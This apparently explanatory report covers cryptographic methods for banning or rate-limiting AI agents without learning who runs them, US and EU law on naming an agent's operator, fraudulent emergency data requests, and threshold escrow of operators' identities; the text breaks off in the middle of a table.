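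Aviation handles that problem better. On March 10, 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another had crashed in Indonesia. China's regulator grounded the type the next day, and the US Federal Aviation Administration followed on March 13. The US order applied to two variants, the 737-8 and 737-9, while older 737s kept flying. Regulators could be that precise because official records list the exact type of every registered aircraft. When the US agency lifted the order in November 2020, each aircraft still needed revised flight-control software and other changes before it could carry passengers again. The rule in effect specified a software release, and maintenance records showed which aircraft complied.

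Someone with a model's weights can disguise the model as another and make a thousand copies overnight, which an airline can't do with a 737 MAX. An agent rule that relies on names alone will therefore work only for deployers that report them honestly.

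## Can an agent be cut off without revealing who runs it?

Yes, a service can refuse an agent without knowing who runs it. Cryptography makes this possible even when the service cannot tell which visits came from the same agent. Researchers have published methods for this since 2002. The methods differ mainly in who can add an agent to the blocklist and how much a long blocklist slows down everyone else. None of them stops an operator who can easily get a new credential.

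The protection is mostly against the services, since Claire Duval's assistant company already knows who she is.

### A pseudonym on a blocklist

Suppose Duval's agent gets stuck in a loop and posts the same question on a travel forum 300 times. If the agent had shown the forum its identifier, `assistant-4.2:7f3a91`, the forum could add that string to a blocklist and other services could copy the entry, without anyone learning Duval's name. Checking an identifier against the list takes a single lookup, however long the list is.

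But the string also makes her agent trackable from site to site, and because the airline has Duval's name on a ticket, that one booking is enough to link her name to every other visit. A new string for each visit would prevent this, but the forum's ban would then last only until the agent's next visit.

A service that can't identify individual agents has to block a broader group. *Nymble*, by Tsang, Kapadia and colleagues, describes how website administrators who could not single out abusers on Tor, a network that hides users' addresses, blocked all of its known exits. This shut out well-behaved users too. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) warns that blocking the source of one bad request from an AI platform may similarly block all of the platform's customers.

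One compromise is a different pseudonym for each service. The agent keeps a secret number x and shows each service

K = H(service)^x

where H is a hash function that turns the service's name into a number. The arithmetic takes place in a mathematical group where raising a number to the power x is easy and working back to x is infeasible. The forum always sees the same K and can block it, while the airline sees a different K that it cannot match to the forum's.

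*Enhanced Privacy ID* (Brickell and Li, 2007) discusses this option in an existing scheme that lets a security chip prove it is genuine without revealing which chip it is. The paper reports that privacy advocates disliked the option because a service could still link all of a chip's visits. The option is also of little use against a spreading incident, because other services can't use the forum's K to recognize the agent.

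### Accumulators

Camenisch and Lysyanskaya (2002), in *Dynamic Accumulators and Application to Efficient Revocation of Anonymous Credentials*, avoid linking even visits to the same service. An accumulator combines many values into one short number. In their scheme, the issuer gives every credential its own prime number e and publishes

v = u^(e₁ · e₂ · … · eₘ) mod n

where u is a public starting number and n is the product of two large primes that only the issuer knows. Each agent also holds a witness w, which is the same power with the agent's own prime left out, so that

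w^e = v mod n

On each visit, the agent gives the service a zero-knowledge proof that it knows a w and an e that satisfy this equation, and that e belongs to a credential the issuer signed. The proof reveals nothing else, so the service learns only that the agent is in good standing.

A small example without the "mod n" shows how revocation works. Let u be 2 and let three agents have the primes 3, 5 and 7, so v = 2^105. Duval's agent has the prime 3 and the witness 2^35. The issuer revokes the agent with the prime 5 by publishing a new value, v′ = 2^21. The old witness no longer fits, so Duval's agent finds whole numbers a and b for which 3a + 5b = 1, such as a = 2 and b = −1, and computes

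w′ = w^b · v′^a = 2^(−35) · 2^42 = 2^7

This fits, because (2^7)^3 = 2^21. The revoked agent would need whole numbers a and b such that 5a + 5b = 1, and none exist. In the real system, it also cannot take the fifth root of v′, because that requires knowing the factors of n.

The service's work is the same whether the issuer has revoked ten agents or ten million, and adding revocation at most doubles the work of the original proof. Each agent, however, has to catch up on every change since its last visit. Visits made before a revocation stay unlinkable. The service must fetch the current v often, so a revocation reaches it with about the same delay as it would through a status list.

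The forum cannot start a revocation, which is a drawback for containment. The proof hides e, so after 300 posts the forum still has nothing to give the issuer that identifies the agent. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya add their accumulator to a scheme with a form of escrow, in which a manager can open a proof and name the member behind it. Without such a manager, an accumulator helps only if the issuer or deployer finds the faulty agent in its own records.

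### Verifier-local revocation

A group signature shows that some member of a group signed a message, but not which one. In *Group Signatures with Verifier-Local Revocation* (Boneh and Shacham, 2004), revocation notices go only to the services that check signatures, so the other agents don't have to process them.

In simplified form, each agent's credential contains a secret number r. For each request the agent picks a random h and sends the pair

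(h, R), where R = h^r

with a proof that r comes from a valid credential. Two pairs from the same agent look unrelated because h changes. To revoke the agent, the authority publishes its r. The service then tries every published value rᵢ on each incoming request and refuses the request if

h^(rᵢ) = R

for any i. The agents do nothing extra, but the service's work grows with the list.

Anyone who has kept old pairs can run the same test on them, so publishing r links the agent's past requests at every service that kept its logs. In *Verifier-Local Revocation Group Signature Schemes with Backward Unlinkability from Bilinear Maps*, Nakanishi and Funabiki point out this weakness in Boneh and Shacham's scheme and offer a scheme without it. A common remedy is to divide time into periods and publish a value that works only from the current period onward. In *Group Signatures with Verifier-Local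 Revocation and Backward Unlinkability in the Standard Model*, Libert and Vergnaud note that people can lose a credential because it was stolen or because they chose to leave, and neither is a reason to expose what they did before. The same is true of an operator whose agent malfunctioned.

If an authority holds every agent's r so that it can revoke any of them, it can also run the test on any request and find out who sent it.

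### Blocking an agent from a single request

Tsang, Au and colleagues (2007), in *Blacklistable Anonymous Credentials*, remove the authority from the decision. An issuer enrols each user once, without learning the user's secret x, and plays no part in later bans. On every visit the user leaves a ticket made of a random serial number s and a tag

t = H(s‖service)^x

where ‖ means that the two strings are joined. To ban whoever made a request, the service puts that request's ticket on its list. Every later visitor must prove in zero knowledge that it holds a valid credential for some x, that its new ticket uses the same x, and that for every listed ticket (sᵢ, tᵢ)

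tᵢ ≠ H(sᵢ‖service)^x

The proof also signs a random challenge from the service, so nobody can replay an old one.

In a version of the forum's case with very small numbers, Duval's agent has x = 7, another agent has x = 5, and every result is the remainder after dividing by 23.

| Step | Duval's agent (x = 7) | Other agent (x = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: H(s₁‖forum) = 3, and the agent leaves a ticket | 3^7 = 2 | Does not visit |
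| Tuesday: the forum's list contains (s₁, 2), and each agent tests itself | 3^7 = 2, a match | 3^5 = 13, no match |
| Tuesday: H(s₂‖forum) = 13, and the agent leaves a new ticket | Cannot give the proof and disconnects | 13^5 = 4, and the forum serves it |

A moderator who finds the 300 posts on Tuesday morning needs only Monday's ticket to cut off the agent. The forum never sees 7 and still cannot tell whether Duval's agent visited the week before. With numbers this small, anyone could find x by trying every value, so the 2007 implementation used 160-bit numbers.

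The ban takes effect immediately at that service because the service rejects any login in progress when the list changes. Deleting the ticket lifts the ban, so the list also works for quarantine. A follow-up paper, *BLAC*, adds a rule that blocks a user only after a set number of offences, which would suit a forum that tolerates one bad post.

The forum could also send the ticket to the assistant company, if the agent's web requests carry the company's signature. The company runs the agents, so it can read their secrets. It could compute H(s₁‖forum)^x for each customer until one result equals 2, then stop the faulty agent without telling the forum whose it was. Testing a million customers would take about 17 minutes at a millisecond each. This would not work for agents on users' own laptops, because their secrets stay there.

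The main drawback is the amount of computation, because every visitor must prove, for each entry on the list, that it was not responsible. Tsang and colleagues measured this on a desktop computer of the time.

| Tickets on the list | Time to log in | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 s | 0.8 KB |
| 400 | 1.19 s | 108.6 KB |
| 1,600 | 4.53 s | 431.8 KB |

At these rates, if the service banned the 1,000 faulty agents in the earlier example, each login by a well-behaved agent would take almost three seconds and about 270 kilobytes of data. Newer processors would cut the time but not the data. A single agent can also fill the list by opening hundreds of sessions at once, because the service cannot link the tickets to each other. Tsang and colleagues suggest capping each user's logins, for example at ten a day.

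Sharing tickets between services is harder because the tag depends on the service's name, so the airline cannot use the forum's ticket. Any service could use it if agents computed t = H(s)^x instead. But Tsang and colleagues point out that if Wikipedia imported only YouTube's tickets, it would know that anyone it turned away had been on YouTube. A list pooled from hundreds of services would reveal much less about where an agent had been, but it would be longer and slower to check.

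### Revoking a signature in EPID

Brickell and Li, who worked at Intel, designed Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) so that a hardware device could prove it was genuine without identifying itself. In a later version, Brickell and Li, in *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation*, use two revocation lists. A correctly made signature is valid if and only if

sk ∉ pRL and Σ ∩ sRL = ∅

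Here sk is the device's secret key, pRL is a list of leaked keys, Σ is the set of all signatures the device has made, and sRL is a list of revoked signatures.

The service checks the first condition without the device's help, by testing each leaked key against the signature, as in verifier-local revocation. Listing a key therefore makes all of the device's earlier signatures traceable, which Brickell and Li intended as a penalty. For the second condition, the device proves that its key made none of the listed signatures, much as visitors do in the system of Tsang and colleagues. Revoking one signature does not make the device's other signatures traceable.

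In one example, an attacker extracts the secret key from a chip, uses it to obtain a key that unlocks protected media, and builds the media key into a copying program. Investigators who find the program can recover the media key, look up the signature the attacker used to obtain it, and revoke that signature without needing the chip's own key. The same steps would work if an agent used a signed request to obtain a password that later turned up in an attack.

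In EPID, a central revocation manager keeps the lists, so one entry can block a device at every service that uses them. This is closer to what containment needs than a separate list for each forum. But Brickell and Li accepted their method's heavy computation because they expected revocation to be rare, since extracting a key from hardware takes a physical attack. Agents go wrong through faulty software and malicious prompts, and one incident could add thousands of entries.

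The 2007 paper applies the same idea to driving licences on smart cards, which resemble the licences held in today's digital wallet apps. The holder can prove to a restaurant that the licence is valid and has not been suspended or reported lost, and the restaurant cannot tell if the same licence is used again the next night. With an ordinary status list, the restaurant would see the licence's position in the list on the first night and recognise it on the second.

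### Rate limits instead of bans

Recent proposals for agents mostly limit how much each agent can do and keep no list of banned agents. Cloudflare starts from Privacy Pass, a protocol in which an issuer signs tokens without seeing them. Each token is a random string with a signature. A website accepts the token if the signature is valid and the website has not received the string before. The AI platform would decide how many tokens each customer gets, such as 100 an hour. Nobody can link a token to a customer or withdraw it.

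The IETF's Privacy Pass group is discussing two newer designs. With an Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC), one issuance lets the agent make up to N unlinkable requests at each website, and the website cannot revoke the credential. If N is 100, a malfunctioning agent can make 5,000 requests across 50 websites, even if all 50 operators want to stop it. An Anonymous Credit Token (ACT) contains a hidden balance, and the website issues a new token with a lower balance after each request. The website can ban the agent by not issuing the next token.

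A ban of this kind works only if the website judges the request before it renews the token. Tsang and colleagues raised the same objection in 2007 to an older design with renewable tokens, because services usually discover misbehaviour long after the user has left. The forum that finds the 300 posts the next morning would already have renewed the token. Cloudflare's partial solution is to deduct more credit for suspicious requests, so an agent with a bad pattern runs out sooner.

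Cloudflare also describes pairing each use of an ARC with a renewable token that works at every site. If one website refused to renew the token, the agent would be cut off everywhere. Cloudflare counts this as a limitation, because a request that breaks one site's rules may be fine at another. Such a wide cutoff would be an advantage during an incident, but one careless website could also disable an agent everywhere. The agent would also have to finish each request before starting the next.

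These designs are efficient because the work of checking a credential does not depend on how many agents are banned. In Cloudflare's tests, the server took 0.74 milliseconds to check an ARC and 1.8 milliseconds to check and renew an ACT. However, the website needs the issuer's private key to check either one, so a credential issued by Cloudflare works only at sites that use Cloudflare. Versions that anyone could check are possible but less efficient.

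IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft built on Privacy Pass and ARC, supports per-agent limits but not allow lists or deny lists. The draft correctly states that abuse controls that need the abuser's identity are incompatible with anonymous authentication. However, the tickets of Tsang and colleagues show that a deny list can work without an identity, so the main obstacle is probably cost.

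Per-website limits would also do little against agents that keep moving to new sites. In the earlier example, 1,000 agents each contacted six new services an hour, and each contact would have been the agent's first request to that service. Only a cap across all services would have slowed them.

| Method | What the service learns | Who can revoke | Earlier visits linkable after a ban? | Cost of a longer list |
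|---|---|---|---|---|
| One identifier everywhere | Every visit by that agent, at any site | Issuer, or each service for itself | Yes, and before it | None |
| Pseudonym per service | Every visit to that service | That service | Yes, and before it, at that service | None |
| Accumulator | Agent is in good standing | Issuer, if it knows which credential | No | Agents update after each change |
| Verifier-local revocation | Agent is not on the list | Authority that holds r | Yes, unless the scheme prevents it | Service, per entry |
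| Blocklistable credential | Agent is not on the list | Each service, from one ticket | No | Agent and service, per entry |
| EPID, revoked signature | Device made none of the listed signatures | Revocation manager | No | Device and service, per entry |
| EPID, leaked key | Device's key is not on the list | Revocation manager | Yes | Service, per entry |
| ARC | Agent is within its limit | Nobody | No | No list |
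| ACT | Agent has credit left | Each service, by not renewing | No | No list |

### Fresh credentials after a ban

Banning a credential is effective only to the extent that getting another is difficult. Tsang and colleagues assume that the issuer gives each legitimate user one credential, and they do not try to stop people from enrolling under several identities. In their scheme, a user who claims to have lost a credential gets a replacement that is linkable for a set time, and this period grows if the user keeps asking for replacements.

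Agents make this harder because a customer may start dozens of them a day. If every session gets its own credential, Duval can escape a ban by opening a new session. If she has one credential for her whole account, the forum's ban also stops her other agents, including those that work properly. As a compromise, an issuer could give each customer five credentials a day, each good for 100 requests per site. An operator could then make at most 500 requests a day at any one site, even by switching credentials after each ban.

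That limit holds only if accounts are scarce. Cloudflare argues that AI platforms would enforce the limit because an issuer could stop trusting a platform that gave out too many tokens. Apple's Private Access Tokens, in use since 2022, limit supply by requiring a device that Apple vouches for. Mozilla (2026) accepts that the use of these tokens is evidence that rate limits are effective, but objects that they require the manufacturer to control the user's device. It also says their design cannot use other sources of scarcity without losing its privacy. Agents in data centres have no such device, so the scarce item would more likely be a paid account or a verified person.

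### Small groups

An anonymous credential hides an agent among those that could have sent the same request, and that group may be small. The IETF draft notes that a platform with many subscribers may have only a few who visit a given site. If four of the assistant company's customers use the travel forum, a credential that names the company leaves four candidates, and a question about Lisbon might be enough to identify the customer. Several companies could share one issuer to make the group larger, but then the forum would no longer know which company to call.

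A service can also shrink the group on purpose. To track one visitor, the forum could show everyone a list that contains only that visitor's ticket. Only the agent that left the ticket would be unable to give the proof, so the forum could link its two visits. Tsang and colleagues' guarantee does not rule this out, since it is only that the service learns nothing beyond whether the visitor is on the list, or was at the time of an earlier visit.

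In Brickell and Li's licence example, the card checks that a revocation list is authentic before responding, which would stop a restaurant from making up its own. This helps only if whoever signs the lists is honest. *EPID with Malicious Revocation* (Sanders and Traoré, 2020) studies which guarantees still hold when a dishonest party writes the list, and its designs do not require the device to run significant tests on the lists before signing.

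### Cutting off a class when attributes are hidden

Services can apply a rule such as "refuse Lumen 3 in TripKit below release 2.6" to credentials that hide the model and the release. The agent proves that at least one part of the rule does not apply to it, without revealing which part. For the release number, the proof can use the method Cloudflare describes for balances, which writes a number in binary to show that it is not negative. An agent on release 3.1 subtracts 26 from 31 and proves that the result is a sum of powers of two, here 4 + 1. An agent on release 2.4 gets −2, which is not such a sum, so it cannot give this proof. The service learns only that the first agent passes.

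A service can learn more about an agent by asking repeated questions. If it may ask any yes-or-no question about the agent's release, it can identify the exact release among 64 in six questions by halving the range each time. Agents would therefore need to answer only questions based on rules that a recognised body has published.

Hidden attributes also make the rule harder to discover. The forum and the hotel platform may notice that all their faulty visitors run Lumen 3 in an old TripKit, but only if credentials show the model and the scaffold. Unlinkable visits also prevent services from adding up one agent's malformed requests across 40 sites. A deployer can still see patterns among its own agents, but a fault that appears in only a few agents at each of 20 deployers could go unnoticed until they compared their records.

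## When may an agent's operator be named without a court order?

In the United States, a company may name a customer to the authorities without a court order if it believes in good faith that someone could die or suffer serious physical injury. In the European Union, a public prosecutor can order a company in another member state to name a customer in any criminal case. In an emergency, police can send the order before anyone has approved it. An agent that has caused only financial losses does not meet the US or the EU definition of an emergency.

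These rules protect operators such as Claire Duval, because a credential that names her agent's deployer does not name her.

### Why responders might need the name

Suppose Duval's agent has booked and cancelled hundreds of rooms, and the assistant company has stopped it. Knowing her name could still help, because she may not know what happened and may restart the agent. She may also run agents with the same faulty instructions at another company, where the assistant company cannot see them. If the hotel platform wants compensation or the police suspect an attack, someone will need the logs.

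The assistant company can handle most of this without telling anyone else who she is. Outsiders need her name mainly if she does not answer and has agents running elsewhere, perhaps on her own laptop.

Naming the operator is also less urgent than cutting off the agent, because the legal routes to a name are slow compared with the agent. The shortest deadline in EU law is eight hours after the company receives the order. At the earlier example's rate of 6,000 contacts an hour, waiting eight hours for a name before cutting off the agent would allow 48,000 contacts. A mistaken disclosure is also harder to undo than a mistaken block, because the assistant company can restart Duval's agent but cannot take back her address once the police have it.

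### Voluntary disclosure in the United States

The US Stored Communications Act limits what providers of communication and remote computing services may disclose about their customers. Section 2702, quoted here from an older copy of the text, *§ 2702. Disclosure of Contents*, bars providers that serve the public from giving customer records to "any governmental entity". Duval's name is a customer record, but her messages to the agent would probably count as the contents of communications, which have their own rules.

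Both rules have an exception for emergencies. Under subsection (b)(8), which FindLaw reproduces, a provider may give contents to a governmental entity if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving "danger of death or serious physical injury" requires immediate disclosure. Subsection (c)(4) applies the same test to customer records, including names.

No judge approves the disclosure, before or afterwards. The police can ask for it, but the provider may refuse because the statute only permits disclosure. Congress loosened the test in 2002. The earlier wording, preserved in amendment notes on the US government's govinfo site, required a provider to believe "reasonably" that the danger was "immediate", and the current wording has neither word.

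According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2702*, the Attorney General must report to Congress each year how many accounts the Department of Justice obtained through emergency disclosures. The requirement doesn't cover disclosures to state and local police.

It is unclear how well the Act fits an AI assistant. A company that stores and processes Duval's sessions on its servers looks like a remote computing service, but Congress wrote the Act in 1986. If a court decided the Act did not cover the company, section 2702 would not stop the company from naming her, although its contract with her or a privacy law might.

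Outside emergencies, investigators normally need a warrant or subpoena. Even in the United States, some agencies can subpoena basic customer details without asking a judge, so they do not always need a court order.

### Compulsory orders in the European Union

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation (2023/1543) has applied since August 18, 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU E-Evidence* (2026), an authority in one member state can send a binding order directly to a provider's representative in another, where it previously had to go through that country's authorities. The regulation also covers US companies with many users in the EU, wherever they store their data.

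The rules depend on the type of data the authority requests. Names, addresses and billing details are subscriber data, the least protected category. IP addresses follow the same rules if the authority wants them only to identify a user. Content and traffic data, such as login times, have stronger protection. The table gives the main conditions in the adopted articles, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2018)225* reproduces.

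| | Name and contact details | Traffic data and content |
|---|---|---|
| Who can issue the order | Judge, court, investigating judge or prosecutor | Judge, court or investigating judge |
| Offences covered | All | Maximum sentence of at least three years, plus listed cyber, payment-fraud, child-abuse and terrorism offences |
| Normal deadline | 10 days | 10 days |
| Emergency deadline | 8 hours | 8 hours |
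| Can police act before approval in an emergency? | Yes, but they must seek approval within 48 hours | No |
| Does the provider's country review the order? | Only if the provider fails to comply | Usually, with 10 days to object, or 96 hours in an emergency |

Outside emergencies, police and other investigators can also prepare an order, but someone listed in the first row must approve it before they send it. A prosecutor can sign an order for a name, so the ordinary ten-day route does not require a judge.

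An emergency means an imminent threat to a person's life, physical integrity or safety. A threat to critical infrastructure counts only if disrupting that infrastructure would put people in such danger, for example by cutting off basic supplies. This definition covers more kinds of harm than the US test, but the threat must be imminent, which US law no longer requires.

Police can skip prior approval only if they cannot get it in time and their national law would let them do the same in a domestic case. If the judge or prosecutor later refuses approval, the police must withdraw the order and delete the data or restrict its use.

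The provider has much less freedom to refuse than in the United States. It can point out that an order is incomplete, that it cannot comply, or that the data may be legally protected, for example under press-freedom rules. It can also object that the order conflicts with the law of a country outside the EU, which suspends the order until a court reviews it. This conflict should be rare when a US company holds the name, because US law restricts disclosing content to foreign governments much more than disclosing customer records. Loksa (2026), in *E-Evidence Regulation in Force*, notes that providers generally have no independent remedy against the order itself and can face penalties of up to 2 percent of worldwide turnover.

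If the provider still does not comply, the authority that issued the order can ask its counterpart in the provider's country to enforce it. The counterpart has five working days to decide and can refuse only on listed grounds, such as a manifest breach of fundamental rights. The issuing authority must tell Duval about the disclosure, although it may delay this to protect the investigation. She can challenge the order in the courts of the issuing authority's country.

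An order can use a unique identifier instead of a name, so police could send the assistant company the string `assistant-4.2:7f3a91` from the hotel platform's logs and ask whose agent it was. The regulation covers only data the provider already holds when the order arrives, so police cannot use it to follow an agent as it works. A provider also does not have to comply if it cannot identify the person as a customer, according to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *European Production Orders and European Preservation Orders for electronic evidence* (2023). If Duval's agent had used an anonymous credential, the forum would have no name to give, and police would have to ask the deployer or whoever held her identity in escrow.

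If responders only want to save evidence, a European Preservation Order requires the provider to keep the data for 60 days, a period that can be extended by 30. The order can be issued for any offence, but the police receive none of the data until they obtain a second order.

If a provider's representative does not respond in an emergency, the authority may send the order to any of the provider's other offices or representatives in the EU. The preamble originally extended this to providers that had not appointed a representative on time. *Corrección de errores del Reglamento (UE) 2023/1543*, a July 2026 correction in the Official Journal of the European Union, removed that extension and left the deadlines unchanged. A new agent company that has not yet appointed a representative may therefore be the hardest to reach quickly.

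### An incident that only costs money

Suppose the cancelled bookings cost the hotel platform €200,000, the agent has stopped, and Duval does not answer the assistant company's messages. Nobody is in physical danger.

Under US law, the emergency exception does not apply to the hotel platform's loss, however large. Another exception lets a provider make disclosures needed to protect "the rights or property of the provider" (U.S. Code, 2010), and section 2702 has a matching exception for customer records. But the provider here is the assistant company, so these exceptions would help only if the agent had also harmed that company, perhaps by running up unpaid bills.

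The hotel platform has an easier route to Duval's name than the police do. Section 2702's ban on disclosing customer records covers only disclosure to governmental entities, so it would not prevent the assistant company from giving the platform the name, though a contract or another privacy law might. This seems backwards if the aim is to protect operators, since the platform wants to recover its money and answers to no court for how it uses the name.

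EU law gives the police no emergency route either, because a hotel platform's losses do not threaten anyone's safety. Even the ten-day route may be unavailable. Under the preamble, an order must concern a specific criminal offence that has already taken place, and a software fault that nobody intended may not be a crime. The platform would then have to sue and get the name through national civil procedure.

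| Incident | US emergency exception | EU eight-hour order | EU ten-day order for the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty agent costs a hotel platform €200,000 | No | No | Probably not, since there may be no crime |
| An operator uses an agent to defraud the platform | No | No | Yes |
| An agent is blocking a hospital's emergency admissions | Yes | Yes, if police can point to an offence | Yes, on the same condition |
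| The hospital is working again and every copy of the agent has stopped | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes, on the same condition |

The last two rows show that a successful cut-off weakens the case for emergency disclosure. Once the agents have stopped, the danger has usually passed, and investigators can wait ten days or get a subpoena. The exception would still apply if the operator had other agents that could endanger patients and only the operator could say where they were running.

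If the agent had broken into the hotel platform's systems, a judge could have ordered disclosure of traffic data and content even if the maximum sentence was under three years, because the regulation lists attacks on information systems among its cyber offences. One reason given in the preamble is that such offences may do little harm each time but a lot in total. Many agent incidents follow this pattern, but the exception can apply only to those that involve a crime.

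The regulation applies to online services that let users communicate with each other, or that store or process data for users where storage is an essential part of the service. The travel forum qualifies, and so would a hotel platform on which guests can message hotels. An airline that only sells tickets probably does not. Whether the assistant company is covered depends on how essential its storage of Duval's sessions is to its service. The regulation excludes financial services, so it does not cover banks and payment firms, the companies most likely to know who paid in a case about money.

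### How often companies hand over data

Emergency requests are common at phone companies. According to a Verizon transparency report cited by Krebs on Security (2024), police and other agencies asked the company for customer data over 127,000 times between July and December 2023. More than 36,000 of these were emergency requests, or about 200 a day. Verizon provided records in response to about 90 percent of all requests, but the rate for emergency requests alone may differ.

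Verizon's numbers are a poor guide to the emergency requests an AI company would receive. Police have reason to contact a phone company in many emergencies unrelated to online crime, such as a search for a missing person. The numbers also predate the wide use of agents.

Kodex, which screens police requests for technology firms, had a much smaller caseload. It processed 1,597 emergency requests in the 12 months to November 2024, and 485 (about 30 percent) failed a second round of verification. Some of those may have been genuine requests with missing paperwork. Even so, a company that approved 90 percent of such requests would have accepted many that Kodex's checks rejected.

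Better numbers should come from the EU. Since August 18, 2026, member states have had to record the number of emergency orders, how long providers take to answer, and how often a judge or prosecutor later refused approval. The European Commission's first compiled report is due by the end of June 2028. The refusal count will be especially useful because it will show how often police used the emergency route without good reason.

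### Fake emergencies

Criminals can exploit a rule that lets companies disclose data quickly and without a judge's approval. According to PYMNTS's *FBI Alerts Companies About Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024), reports emerged in 2022 that hackers were using email accounts and websites associated with police departments to send official-looking requests claiming that somebody was in danger.

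Criminals later began selling the method as a service. The FBI's notice to companies, *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (November 4, 2024), describes one criminal who offered lessons in it for $100 in August 2023 and another who claimed in March 2024 to control government email accounts from more than 25 countries. Krebs on Security found a seller charging $1,000 to $3,000 per successful request and offering a refund if the company did not supply the data.

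Forged requests can be detailed. One criminal sent PayPal a fake international request about a child-trafficking investigation, with a case number and a legal code. PayPal refused it. In December 2023, criminals told companies that a person would suffer greatly or die unless the companies answered immediately. Such requests are difficult to handle because someone could die if the company delays, but a quick answer to a fake could expose a customer.

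A caller could try to get an operator's name by falsely claiming that a runaway agent was interfering with a hospital, and the deployer's staff might have no quick way to check. The deployer's records would be valuable to a stalker or a thief because they connect each agent's activity to a paying customer.

Companies have added several checks. The FBI advises staff to look for doctored signatures and logos, to make sure the legal codes belong to the country that supposedly sent the request, and to contact both the sender and the authority if in doubt. Kodex requires officials to register before they can send requests to its customers, and gives higher ratings to those with a long record of valid requests. If one customer receives a fake, Kodex can block the sender from reaching the others. By November 2024, 60 technology companies were sending all law enforcement requests through Kodex, and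 it had suspended nearly 4,000 law enforcement users in a year.

Such a system still depends on the police keeping their accounts secure. Some sellers claim to offer access to Kodex accounts. Matt Donahue, the former FBI agent who founded Kodex, said he had alerted the US cybersecurity agency CISA more than a dozen times in nine months to hacked government email addresses it did not know about.

The EU's regulation builds verification into the channel by requiring authorities and providers to exchange orders and data through a secure IT system, with qualified electronic signatures or seals where a document needs them. This makes a forged letter from a hacked mailbox much less useful. But authorities may use other suitable channels until the requirement takes effect, or if the system fails. Someone who stole an official's access to the system could also send an order that looked genuine, and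 the provider would have only eight hours to notice.

Donahue described a scam in which an impersonator first asks a company only to freeze an account, which builds trust, and returns days or weeks later to ask for the money in it. A false request to suspend an agent could build trust for a later request in the same way. The suspension could also do damage itself if the agent was doing something important.

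Even with that risk, a deployer facing an emergency request is usually better off suspending the agent, then checking the request before naming the operator. If the request is genuine, the suspension ends most of the danger while staff call the agency back on a number they already have. If it is fake, the operator loses a few hours of the agent's work but stays anonymous.

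## Could operators' identities be held in escrow for emergencies?

Yes, an agent's credential can carry its operator's identity in encrypted form, so that the services that accept the agent cannot read it and only several independent key holders acting together can decrypt it. Cryptographers worked out how to do this in the 1990s. Responders may not need it often, because services can cut off an agent without knowing who operates it, and the deployer usually knows the customer already.

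Escrow would help against forged emergency requests, because an impostor would have to convince several organisations to release Claire Duval's name. If the assistant company alone holds the name, one employee who believes a false story can give it away.

### From enrolment to notice

*Identity Escrow* (Kilian and Petrank, 1997) introduced the idea. One of its examples is a parking garage, which normally needs to know only that a driver is entitled to park. But if someone is murdered there, the police will want to know who was inside. Without escrow, the garage must either record every driver's name or have no names to give the police. The literature calls the key holders "escrow agents", but "trustees" avoids confusion with AI agents.

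Suppose Duval now runs an agent on her own laptop, so no assistant company has a record of it. A joint encryption key has been published by five trustees, perhaps a court office, a data protection authority, a university, a consumer group and an industry body. At enrolment, Duval shows her passport to an issuer, which signs a credential containing a customer number. The trustees take no part in enrolment or everyday use. Kilian and Petrank suggest that a trustee could keep its equipment in a bank vault until somebody needs it.

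When the agent visits the travel forum, it encrypts the customer number to the trustees' key and sends the ciphertext with a zero-knowledge proof that the number comes from a valid credential. The forum stores both. The agent encrypts the number again each time, because services could track the agent if the ciphertext stayed the same.

If the agent misbehaves, the forum blocks it first. Police who need the operator's name then get the stored ciphertext from the forum and send it to the trustees with the legal basis for their request. Kilian and Petrank count having to get the ciphertext from the forum as a safeguard, because a dishonest trustee has nothing to decrypt until a service hands over a record. Three trustees check the request and together recover the customer number, which the issuer matches to Duval.

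A system for emergencies would need two things that the 1997 design does not include. Each trustee would have to log who requested a record, which record they requested and on what authority. Somebody would also have to notify Duval, after a delay if early notice would let her destroy evidence.

### Three trustees out of five

Threshold decryption lets any three of the five trustees open a record and prevents any two from doing so. One common method starts from an encryption scheme that Kilian and Petrank also use, called ElGamal. With a secret key X and a public key Y = g^X, anyone can encrypt a message M by choosing a random r and sending

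(A, B) = (g^r, M · Y^r)

The holder of X recovers the message as M = B / A^X. To split X, the trustees use a curve

f(t) = X + at + bt²

where a and b are random, and trustee number i receives the share f(i). Three points determine such a curve and therefore X. Two points reveal nothing, because for every possible X there is a curve that passes through both.

In this example with very small numbers, results are remainders after dividing by 23, and exponents are remainders after dividing by 11. Let g = 2, X = 5 and f(t) = 5 + 2t + 2t², so Y = 9 and the five shares are 9, 6, 7, 1 and 10. Duval's customer number is 13. Her agent picks r = 4 and sends the forum (16, 9). On its next visit it picks r = 2 and sends (4, 18), which looks unrelated to the first pair.

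Police submit the record (16, 9), and trustees 1, 3 and 4 answer.

| Trustee | Share | Answer, 16^share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 18 | −2 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 1 |

The weights depend only on which trustees answered. Combining the answers gives 8² · 18⁻² · 16 = 6, which equals 16⁵. Dividing 9 by 6 gives 13, Duval's number. No trustee saw X or another trustee's share, and the three answers open only this record. In a real system, the trustees would also generate X jointly, so nobody would ever have the whole key.

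Group signatures offer a similar route. *Nicknames for Group Signatures* (2025) describes an issuer that admits members and a separate opener that can identify who signed a message. The opener also produces a proof that anyone can check, so it cannot blame the wrong member. In the version that Kilian and Petrank adapt, the agent signs a fresh challenge containing the time and the service's name. Opening the signature yields a code that only the issuer can match to a person. If the issuer has closed or refuses to help, nobody learns the name. Kilian and Petrank note that this may be a weakness or an extra protection, depending on the use.

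Opening one signature can also expose an operator's other visits. *Sponsored Group Signature and its Application to Privacy-preserving Guest Access* (2026) points out that if a scheme lets services link a member's signatures, identifying the signer of one reveals who signed the rest. If an agent used a fixed pseudonym at the forum, its operator would therefore lose anonymity for every post there, including harmless ones.

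The number of trustees required to release an identity is a compromise between speed and security. Suppose trustees fail independently, and each answers a genuine request within half an hour 80 percent of the time and has a 5 percent chance of being corrupt or fooled. Both figures are invented.

| Trustees needed | Genuine request opened within half an hour | Enough trustees corrupt or fooled |
|---|---|---|
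| 1 of 1 | 80% | 5% |
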